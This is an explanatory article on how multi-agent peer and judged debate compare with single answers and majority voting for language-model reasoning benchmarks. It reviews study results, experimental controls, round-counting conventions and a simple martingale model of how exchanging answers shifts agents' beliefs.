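# Single-turn answers and multi-turn debate as ways of testing the reasoning of language models

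## What is being compared when a model answers once and when it debates?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To test how well a model reasons, researchers give it questions with known answers, in subjects such as arithmetic, science or reading comprehension, and count how many it gets right. Usually they ask each question once and score the reply. In a debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, respond to one another over multiple turns, and the researchers score the final answer.

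"Debate" covers two different procedures. In peer debate, the participants answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again and vote. In judged debate, two participants argue before a judge, who decides which is right. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes them by purpose. Peers exchange answers to improve their joint output, whereas a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers the judge may be unable to check alone. A good result for one procedure is therefore weak evidence that the other works.

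The question "What is 3 + 4 × 5 + 2 − 6 × 2?" can serve as an example throughout. The right answer is 13, but someone who adds 3 and 4 before multiplying gets 25. The question has the same form as the arithmetic questions in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose released code picks the six numbers at random from the whole numbers 0 to 29.

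### One answer, and a vote over several

In single-turn answering, the model gets the question once and gives one answer. It may answer directly ("25") or write out its reasoning first ("4 × 5 is 20 and 6 × 2 is 12, so 3 + 20 + 2 − 12 = 13. The answer is 13."). Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. The answer is still single-turn, however long it is, because nobody responds to it.

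Whether a model gives the same answer twice depends on how the software picks each token. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, after the software has sharpened or flattened them using a setting called the temperature, T. To do this, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

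Sampling several replies to the same question allows a vote on the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models for written reasoning, sampled 40 replies to each question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. They called the method self-consistency; most later work also calls it majority voting. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones agree less often. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single greedy answer that also included written reasoning. Weighting each reply by its length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1%). The method needs answers that a program can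 match, so it suits sums and multiple-choice questions much better than essays.

Suppose three sampled replies to the sum are 13, 25 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. A majority vote returns 13, while a reply picked at random from the three would be right two times out of three. The vote still only combines single-turn answers, because no reply has influenced any other.

### Peer debate

Du and colleagues proposed peer debate as a way to get better answers out of models that already exist. It needs neither a judge nor any further training. Their code for school maths problems works as follows:

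1. Each of three agents, all copies of one model with separate conversation histories, gets the question and answers it independently.
2. Each agent then receives the full answers of the other two, with a request to use them as additional information and answer the question again.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Every agent works from the answers of the previous round, so nobody has the advantage of speaking last.
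4. A program extracts the final number from each agent's last reply and returns the most frequent one.

If the agents first answer the sum with 13, 25 and 13, the agent that answered 25 then sees its own working alongside two solutions that do the multiplication first. If it finds its mistake and changes its answer to 13, the share of correct agents rises from two thirds to 100%, but the vote still returns 13, as it would have before the debate. Peer debate can beat a vote over its own opening answers only when that vote is wrong, for example when the agents start with 25, 25 and 13 and the correct one persuades the other two. Debate can also do worse than the vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models frequently moved from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' responses.

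Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe both methods in one notation. Agent i gives a first answer yᵢ,₀ to question x. In each later round t it gives yᵢ,ₜ = D(x; Rᵢ,ₜ), where D is one round of debate and Rᵢ,ₜ is the set of answers from round t − 1 that the agent can see, including its own. After T rounds, a voting function V picks the result from the final answers, y₁,ₜ to yₙ,ₜ at t = T. When T is zero, this is a majority vote over the first answers. Every peer debate starts with these independent answers, so their majority vote can be computed without running the models again. The notation also allows for variants. Choi and colleagues tested a sparse form, in which agents see only some of their peers, and a centralised one, in which a single agent combines the others' answers.

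Papers count rounds differently. The simplest convention is to count every pass in which all agents speak as a round, so the independent answers are round one. A round is called an exchange only if the agents have read one another's previous answers. The code of Du and colleagues counts rounds this way. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-ran their debate method on GSM8K in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and labelled the first exchange "round 1", whereas the original code counts it as the second round.

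| Work | Its own wording | Agents | Exchanges | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, school maths code | rounds = 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Du and colleagues, arithmetic code | rounds = 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Huang and colleagues | round 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Wynn and colleagues | T = 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Choi and colleagues, all agents see all | T = 2 | 5 | 2 | 15 |

A "two-round debate" can therefore mean anything from six to fifteen answers. In the arithmetic code, the vote can tie when there are only two agents. The program then returns the first agent's answer, so a debate that ends in disagreement gets that agent's score.

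### Judged debate

Judged debate is older and addressed a different problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how people could train an AI system on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Christiano had been studying ways to split hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate "became a variant of that scheme". In the original game, which is zero-sum, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner.

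The agents learn by self-play, in which the same model plays both sides and improves by trying to beat itself, as programs for Go and chess have done. Irving and colleagues base their hope for the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they treat that claim as something to test in each setting. They also note that once training is over, the user can skip the debate and take the answer an agent would have opened with.

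Another form of the game gives the two debaters different jobs. It runs like this on the sum:

1. A proposer offers a solution: 3 + 4 = 7, times 5 is 35, plus 2 is 37, minus 12 is 25.
2. A critic examines it and objects that 4 × 5 has to come before the addition.
3. The proposer may answer in a rebuttal, for instance by insisting that one works from left to right.
4. The judge, who has the question and the speeches but no answer key, gives a verdict.

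To decide correctly, the judge only has to settle whether multiplication comes first, without doing the calculation. Debate is attractive for supervision because the judge can be weaker than the debaters, as long as they narrow the dispute to something the judge can check.

A good deal depends on whether the debaters may choose their sides. In the prompts that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) prints for its adversarial debate, the affirmative side restates an answer that a model has already given, and the negative side has to disagree and supply an answer of its own. If the first answer to the sum is 13, the negative side must argue for something false. Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which nobody has to lie. Their one experiment with trained judges nevertheless fixed one debater as honest and the other as a liar. Both saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing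 single pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. The classifier was right on 59.4% of images with six random pixels and on 88.9% when the debaters chose them. (The word "round" is slippery here too: Irving and colleagues use it in one place for a single statement and in another for an entire game.)

The usual control for judged debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer before the judge and nobody opposes it. A consultant assigned to defend 25 would present the four tidy steps that lead to it, and the judge might never hear about the order of operations. Comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of having an opponent. To measure the effect of the whole procedure, including any information that the debaters have and the judge lacks, researchers can compare a judge who hears the debate with one who hears no arguments.

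### What papers score as accuracy

Each procedure produces several outputs that a researcher could mark right or wrong, and papers call most of the resulting percentages "accuracy". Suppose both kinds of debate about the sum go wrong. In the debate between peers, one peer gives in to a wrong answer, and in the debate with a judge, the judge believes a critic who is wrong.

| Quantity | What the scored model has seen | Scored output | On the sum |
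|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The question | The only reply | 25, wrong |
| Majority vote | The question, afresh for each reply | Most frequent reply | 13, 25, 13: right |
| Vote after peer debate | The question and the previous answers | Most frequent last reply | 13, 25, 25: wrong |
| Proposer accuracy | The question | The opening solution | 13, right |
| Judge accuracy | The question and the speeches | The verdict | For the critic's 25, wrong |

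Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the proposer is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the judge rules correctly on 50 of those 60 and on 30 of the 40 wrong proposals. Judge accuracy is then 80%. Suppose training then makes both debaters stronger. The proposer is now right on 70 questions, but the critic has also become better at attacking sound solutions, and the judge rules correctly on only 45 of those 70 and on 20 of the other 30. Proposer accuracy has risen by ten percentage points and judge accuracy has fallen by fifteen. The training has produced a model that answers better, which is one use of training on debates, but it has also made the judge's verdict less reliable.

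In peer debate, accuracy also depends on whether we measure one answer, a vote over first answers or a vote after debate. Wynn and colleagues had three copies of the weakest of their three models debate over two exchanges. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 34.2% for one answer to 43.6% for the vote over first answers and 46.4% for the vote after debate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, voting over first answers barely changed the model's accuracy, from 34.0% to 33.6%, and debate lowered it to 24.4%.

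### Why a fair comparison needs three arms

In a peer debate, unlike a single-turn test, the model produces several answers, and those answers influence one another. An experiment that compares only a single answer with a debate cannot separate these two effects. In Wynn and colleagues' study, the middle-ranking model scored 76.4% on GSM8K with one answer and 84.2% after a debate among three copies. But a vote over the three first answers, before any exchange, had already reached 87.6%. The exchange may therefore have lowered accuracy, though the 3.4-point drop is less than one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Choi and colleagues compared single answers, voting and debate on seven benchmarks and concluded that voting accounts for most of the gain that people credit to debate.

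The number of answers in the vote also matters. Huang and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 model from early 2023 and the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, where Du and colleagues had used 100. One answer scored 76.7%. A vote over three answers, one per agent, scored 82.5%, and the debate scored 83.2% after one exchange, so debate looks slightly better. But the debate had used six answers by then, and a vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. After a second exchange, the debate had used nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine scored 88.2%. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing the debate with a vote over its own first answers isolates the effect of the exchange. Comparing it with a vote over as many answers as the whole debate produced tests whether the exchange was the best use of the extra answers, which is a harder test for debate to pass. Debaters also have to read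 their peers' solutions, so matching total tokens instead of answers would allow the vote even more answers.

The single-turn arm also needs a prompt as good as the one the other arms get. Huang and colleagues found an unequal comparison in research on self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer. Earlier work had reported that self-correction raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the feedback prompt contained task instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, single answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. If a debate prompt explained the task better than the single-turn prompt, the resulting gain would likewise be wrongly credited to debate.

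Self-correction can also serve as a fourth arm, because a model may change its answer just because it is asked again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) included this arm in a test of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. The agents scored 73.0% on their first answers, without communicating, 72.0% after three rounds of peer exchange, and 73.6% when they revised alone. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the extra arm separates the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of reading another agent's.

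## Is a debate more accurate than one answer, or than a vote over several?

Peer debate is usually more accurate than a single answer, by a fraction of a percentage point to about seven points in most recent studies. A vote over several independent answers usually improves accuracy by about as much. When researchers gave debate and voting similar budgets, their accuracy was mostly within a point or two, and neither was consistently ahead.

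### The gain over one answer

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model answered 100 questions per task and then went through two exchanges. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It rose by only 0.3 on arithmetic, where most of the models already scored close to 100%. According to the prompts listed in the paper, a lone agent had to double-check its answer where a debater would read its peers' answers. The lone agent apparently had a chance to revise as well, so these are not quite gains over single-turn answering.

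Larger models show gains of a similar size. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 64.3% to 70.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had agents work out a product's attributes, such as the neckline of a dress, from its photograph and listing. After one exchange between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.4%. With o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.5%. Some weaker models gained more; Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, for example, rose from 71.4% to 75.9%. Over three runs of the GPT-4o comparison, the average gain was 2.3 points and the standard deviation of the scores was less than half a point, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the gain.

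A single-turn answer can also improve without debate if the model writes out its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* compares several ways of doing this on Pangu-7B, a small open model from Huawei. The tasks are GSM-Hard, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (programming problems marked by running the code). All the columns below except the second use the model's direct-answer mode.

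| Task | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Peer debate | Critique and revision | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 61.7% | 65.9% | 62.1% | 67.8% | 48.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| HumanEval | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.4% | 89.0% | 78.7% |

Peer debate beat the direct answer on all three tasks, but written reasoning alone gained more on two of them. A simple cycle of critique and revision beat peer debate on all three. Adversarial debate, which forced the debaters to disagree, lost between 4 and 13 points. When the debaters could also write out their reasoning, debate scored 1.5 points higher on ARC-Challenge than written reasoning alone. The comparison did not include voting or equalise the number of calls or tokens, so it cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra answers.

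### What is left after a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring five agents before and after they debated. Their seven benchmarks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), CommonsenseQA, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and a test of predicting which of two replies people preferred. The averages were as follows.

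| Method | Answers per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over first answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 exchanges | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 exchanges | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 exchanges | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer in most of these cases but less accurate than the vote in all of them, even though its agents produced three to six times as many answers as the vote used. Letting each agent see only some of its peers' answers changed little, with best averages of 73.3% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama. With both models, having one central agent combine the answers was less accurate than a single answer.

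The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic questions. The vote answered 99% of them correctly, compared with 76% for the debate after two exchanges and 67% after three. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages are 70.5% for one answer, 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the two-exchange debate, so debate and voting are almost equal. Llama's vote still beats its best debate when arithmetic is excluded, by 69.7% to 67.4%. These results are stronger evidence that voting explains most of debate's gain than that debate generally does harm.

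Choi and colleagues also tried two changes to the debate that use the majority answer. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in the other, it copies the majority answer with a probability of 30%. With the better of the two changes, Qwen averaged 76.3% after two exchanges, slightly below the vote without debate.

They repeated part of the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, one answer scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. The near-tie between the vote and the debate fits the results from the smaller models, but the single-answer score is suspiciously low, eleven points below the 7B model's on the same benchmark. The program may have failed to read some of the larger model's answers, in which case the apparent gain of nearly nineteen points over one answer would reflect little improvement in reasoning.

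Ferreira and colleagues compared each nine-answer debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The two methods also generated nearly the same amount of text, although the debaters read far more. The figures below are averages over all 23 models. In the last column, each debater also had a persona, as explained later.

| Task | Lone agent | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
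|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Mean of these four | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

On the first three tasks, the difference between debate and the vote was too small to distinguish from zero. On CommonsenseQA, the vote won by 2.3 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. Debate had a small lead on arithmetic, but the vote would be ahead without one model, Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% in debate and 67% by vote.

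Averaging over so many models hides large differences between them. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 55% to 40% with Mistral-7B but lost by 78% to 85% with Llama-3.2-3B. Each score comes from only 100 questions, and anyone who had tested just one of these models could have reported a clear result for or against debate, depending on the model.

In the biography task, the agents wrote short lives of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of three other models checked the claims against reference articles. The percentages for this task are the share of checkable claims that the panel found correct. A majority vote cannot pick a biography, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine independent drafts and scored them together. The pool's nine-point lead over debate therefore doesn't measure the quality of any single biography a reader would receive, but it does suggest that reading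 other agents' biographies did little to remove errors.

### More rounds add little

Ferreira and colleagues varied the length of the debate for ten teams, each with three different models. A vote over the teams' first answers scored 84.6% on average. One exchange raised this to 87.2%, and further exchanges left it nearly flat, at 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by the fourth. The teams made up only of weak models gained most at first, from 61.5% to 74.2%, and then lost some of that gain.

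Here one exchange improved on a vote over the debate's opening answers, but on average it did not in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. The difference in team size may explain part of this, because a vote over five opening answers is stronger than a vote over three and leaves the exchange less to correct. Three different models may also all disagree more often, in which case the vote defaults to whichever answer came first, while an exchange can settle the tie. The exchange also doubles the number of answers from three to six, so the 2.6-point gain does not show that an exchange is the best use of six answers.

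The other experiments also favour short debates. GPT-4o's accuracy on product attributes was 87.4% after one exchange and after two, then 86.9% after three and 86.8% after four. Huang and Caragea found that the agents changed their answers 70 times in the first exchange and 20 times in the last, and that from the second exchange on, they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra rounds lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more than two. Accuracy rose as agents were added, up to four, and then fell. Extra rounds sometimes helped on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, but two rounds still gave the highest accuracy.

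Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect little from long debates. In their simplified model, an exchange leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. The first exchange can still improve accuracy in practice, as it did in several of the measured debates.

### Teams of different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so one possible remedy is to have different models debate. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three from a pool of 19 models, with no two models in a team from the same vendor and generation. They sorted the models into strong, middling and weak by their accuracy alone, and the teams covered every combination of these levels. As a control, each team also voted over nine independent answers, three from each model.

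Voting was more accurate than debate, at 89.4% to 88.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, and a second set of questions gave almost the same difference, 0.9 points. Debate was more accurate in only 83 of the 320 team-task pairings, but the median difference was zero, so the vote's advantage comes from a minority of cases. Giving more weight to the votes of members who were more accurate when answering alone increased the advantage to about 1.4 points.

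The debaters corrected one another, but not enough to beat six more independent answers from the same models. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities among their opening answers, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies.

Which models were on the team mattered much more than whether they debated. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% in debate, and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%. In 19 cases on the knowledge tasks, a weak or middling team beat its own best member by at least ten points. In those cases, voting improved on the best member by 16.4 points on average and debate by 13.5, so the gains don't show a benefit from discussion. In practice, this favors combining different small models and taking a vote over their answers.

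A few configurations did favour debate. Debate among three strong models beat the matched vote by 0.4 points, a small but statistically significant margin. With five agents drawn from four models, the weakest used twice, debate beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU. The MMLU result could easily be due to chance, since it is one of twenty comparisons, each pairing a type of team with a task. The result for strong models is more interesting because it leaves open whether stronger models make better use of one another's arguments.

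When one debater is much weaker than the other, it has more to gain. When Huang and Caragea paired GPT-4o with Llama-3.2-11B, Llama improved by 15 to 30 points on several attributes, including heel height and neckline, while GPT-4o lost up to 3.3 points on others. A user who has access to the stronger model may gain nothing from such a debate.

Debate might do better if the models communicated more selectively. In *CortexDebate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters debate, with each model receiving answers only from the peers that a formula rated as useful to it. The formula gives higher ratings to peers that are larger, more confident, more inclined to disagree, or have already taken part in many of the debates. Sun and colleagues claim gains over earlier methods of up to 12.3 points on reasoning tasks and up to 10 on mathematics. These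 are the largest gaps, and the main experiments used 100 questions per benchmark. They capped every debating method at five rounds, but this does not ensure that a vote gets as many answers as a debate. The gains may be real, but they do not yet show that selective debate beats a vote over the same number of answers.

### Personas

A cheaper way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different personas. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual ones, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a dread pirate captain. They chose teams by how differently each model represented the personas internally. To measure this, they turned each persona into a vector, put the similarities between a team's personas into a matrix, and calculated its determinant. For two personas with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if the model represents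 them identically and one if their representations are unrelated.

Teams with the most varied personas did worse than debaters with no persona, by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on CommonsenseQA. When Ferreira and colleagues chose the most similar personas instead, the loss grew to 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Among teams with personas, more variety either made no difference or helped slightly. Playing a role therefore seems to have made these models less accurate, though less so when the roles were more varied.

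These characters had no connection to the task. Choi and colleagues tried occupations that might help, with mixed results. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a programmer and a lawyer reached 93.7% by vote and at most 89.0% by debate. On medical questions, a team with a doctor and a psychologist reached 82.4% by vote and 84.2% by debate. The medical gain is small and limited to one subject, but it is a reason not to dismiss all role assignment because of the pirates' poor results on common-sense questions.

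### The evidence that debate beats a vote

Huang and Caragea gave debate and voting ten calls each to GPT-4o. Two agents debated over five rounds, and the vote used ten independent answers. Over 1,610 products, they report accuracy of 87.9% for debate, 86.7% for the vote and 85.7% for a single answer. Taken at face value, these results favor debate over voting when both use the same number of calls.

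The debate figure, however, appears to combine results from different rounds. It exactly matches the result of taking the best round in each of the five product categories: the fifth round for clothing, the third for home goods, and the second for footwear, jewellery and food. Choosing the round after seeing the scores gives debate an advantage that the vote did not have. Elsewhere in the paper, the full five-round debate has an overall accuracy of 86.8%, although the category scores listed beside it average 87.2%. With either figure, debate's lead over the vote shrinks from 1.2 points to between 0.1 and 0.5. Five agents over two rounds, which also takes ten calls, scored 86.2%, slightly below the vote.

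Their results for a short debate are more favorable. Two agents with a single exchange scored 87.4%, 0.7 points more than the ten-answer vote. This was the best of the seven combinations of agents and rounds they tried, so the lead may be partly luck, but the debate needed only four calls, less than half as many as the vote.

Debate may also suit the visual task better than it suits school mathematics. One agent may rely on the photograph and another on a measurement in the title, and each can point out what the other missed. If most samples overlook the same clue, a vote will repeat the mistake. GPT-4o's score on product size, its weakest attribute, rose from 26.6% to 54% over four exchanges. The score of Phi-3.5-Vision, a weaker model, fell from 37.8% to 13.9% on the same attribute, so the benefit depends on whether the agents can tell good observations from bad ones.

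Wunderlich and colleagues matched the methods on estimated running time, which includes both the calculations and the time needed to move the model's parameters from memory to the processor. They tried 34 configurations, with budgets of up to about twenty times the running time of one answer with written reasoning. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the best vote used ten answers and scored 68.7%, and the best debate used four agents and two rounds and scored 70.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.3-point lead is weak evidence that debate is more accurate, particularly as each method's best configuration was chosen by its score on these same questions.

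Their broader claim, that multi-agent reasoning uses computing time more efficiently, rests mainly on a different method, mixture-of-agents. Several calls to a model propose solutions, and a second layer of calls reads them all and writes improved ones. After one or more such layers, a final call combines the results into one answer. With five proposals per layer and four layers, the method reached 71.4%. It is not peer debate as described in this section, because the agents keep no history of their own positions and do not vote at the end, but it does show that a model can gain from reading other solutions. Choi and colleagues found that a central agent did badly at combining answers, but their models were about a tenth of the size, which may matter when the task is to weigh conflicting arguments.

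Ferreira and colleagues also ran MMLU-Pro and got the opposite order. Averaged over their 23 models, a single agent scored 55.5%, debate 60.8% and the vote 62.8%. Results for individual models vary too much to settle whether debate or voting is more accurate. Debate beat the vote by 15 points with Qwen3.5-9B and lost by 20 with Llama-3.2-3B.

The table sets out what each comparison held equal. A positive difference means that debate scored higher.

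| Comparison | Answers in vote | Answers in debate | What was equal | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 15 | Number of agents | −3.1 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 15 | Number of agents | −2.5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, identical agents | 9 | 9 | Answers and, roughly, generated tokens | −0.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three models per team | 9 | 9 | Answers | −1.0 |
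| Huang and Caragea, five rounds | 10 | 10 | Calls | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 10 | 8 | Estimated running time, roughly | +1.3 |

None of these comparisons held total tokens equal. Doing so would favour the vote further, since Ferreira and colleagues report that the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote.

### Why a saturated benchmark cannot show a gain

Debate and voting can raise a model's accuracy only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. On 100 GSM8K questions, Gemma-4-26B scored 98% alone, 97% in debate and 98% by vote. Even a perfect debate could have added only two points, and the standard error of the original score was 1.4 points. These results are therefore consistent both with debate being useless and with it being very good at correcting mistakes.

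Debate has even less room to improve on a vote than on a single answer, because voting has already made some of the possible gains. When Qwen's vote scored 99% on arithmetic in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, debate could have won by at most one point, but it lost by 23. That loss is real, but including such a benchmark in an average can lower debate's result far more than raise it. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, 13 of the 23 models answered every arithmetic question correctly alone, so their arithmetic results can be used to test only whether debate does harm.

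Ferreira and colleagues study small models partly because a frontier model, one of the most capable available, already scores so high on a saturated benchmark that debate can improve almost nothing. The problem is more with old benchmarks than with strong models. A harder test would leave room for improvement, though the many repeated runs would be expensive. The comparisons between debate and voting described here extend to GPT-4o and to open models of up to 109 billion parameters. Huang and Caragea tested debate with o1 but did not compare it with a vote. Results from much weaker models are therefore a poor basis for judging how debate and voting compare for the frontier reasoning models of 2026.

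Difficulty alone does not give debate an advantage over voting, at least for small models. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Debate led the vote by four points in a pilot with seven models, and by 3.2 points with all 23, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then found that their software had limited several reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking per answer instead of 40,960. The limit hurt the vote more, because independent answers often ran out of space halfway through, while debaters in later rounds could start from what their peers had worked out. With the full allowance, a lone agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

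Wunderlich and colleagues measured where extra computation helps by having the model answer each MMLU-Pro question 20 times. On easy questions, which it got right more than three quarters of the time, the configurations that used the most computation raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6%. On hard questions, which it got right less than a quarter of the time, they raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%. These figures combine all the methods tested, so they support using more computation on hard questions, but not debate in particular.

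That suggests holding a debate only when the first answers look doubtful. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a system that starts with one agent and adds others if the probabilities of that agent's tokens indicate uncertainty. The paper claims a better balance of accuracy and tokens than either fixed votes or fixed debates. But debate doesn't always help with uncertain questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a controller uses three independent answers to choose how to proceed. Debate beat voting only slightly on average in that study, because losses on some questions cancelled many of its wins on others. A rule that could predict which questions debate helps with would make it more useful than that average suggests.

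## Why does exchanging answers add so little to a vote?

An exchange of answers improves on a vote over the agents' first answers only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than right ones. Agents that simply adopt the majority answer will not do this. Choi and colleagues formalized this idea in a mathematical model where an exchange leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Real debates can raise or lower accuracy, depending largely on whether the agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

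### A debate in which agents only count answers

In the model, an agent's belief about a question is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like counts of past evidence. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one leans towards the right answer without being sure of it. To produce an answer, the agent takes two steps:

1. It draws a set of probabilities, one per answer, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. The counts determine where the draws centre, and larger counts keep them closer to that centre.
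2. It picks an answer at random according to those probabilities.

The draw in step 1 represents the agent's uncertainty, and the pick in step 2 represents the randomness of sampling. Averaged over both, the chance of each answer is its count divided by the total, so this agent is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds one to each answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself, and then answers again from the new counts.

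Let S be the agent's total count and p its belief in the right answer, so that its count for the right answer is pS. It sees n answers, of which c are right. Its new belief is

p′ = (pS + c) / (S + n).

Nobody knows c in advance. But if the agents it sees are right with probability p on average, the expected value of c is np, and the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. If the agent has counts of 3 and 2 and observes five answers, the expected result is three right answers and two wrong ones. That would bring its counts to 6 and 4, leaving its belief at 0.6.

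Any single debate will move the belief up or down. The table tracks five identical agents with these starting counts on a question with two possible answers.

| Right answers among the first five | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
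| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 66.7% |

Choi and colleagues compare exchanging answers to Pólya's urn, in which a player draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. A colour drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again, but each colour's expected share of the urn stays equal to its starting share.

The martingale result concerns one agent's belief, and the last column shows the vote. A vote over the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time, slightly more often than the 66.7% after the exchange. The exchange gives all five agents the same counts, so an unlucky first round misleads them all. If each agent starts at 40% instead, the exchange raises the vote's accuracy slightly, from 31.7% to 33.3%.

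The result assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets it, so the model predicts no gain from solitary self-correction either. The condition can fail when agents see only some of their peers or start with different beliefs.

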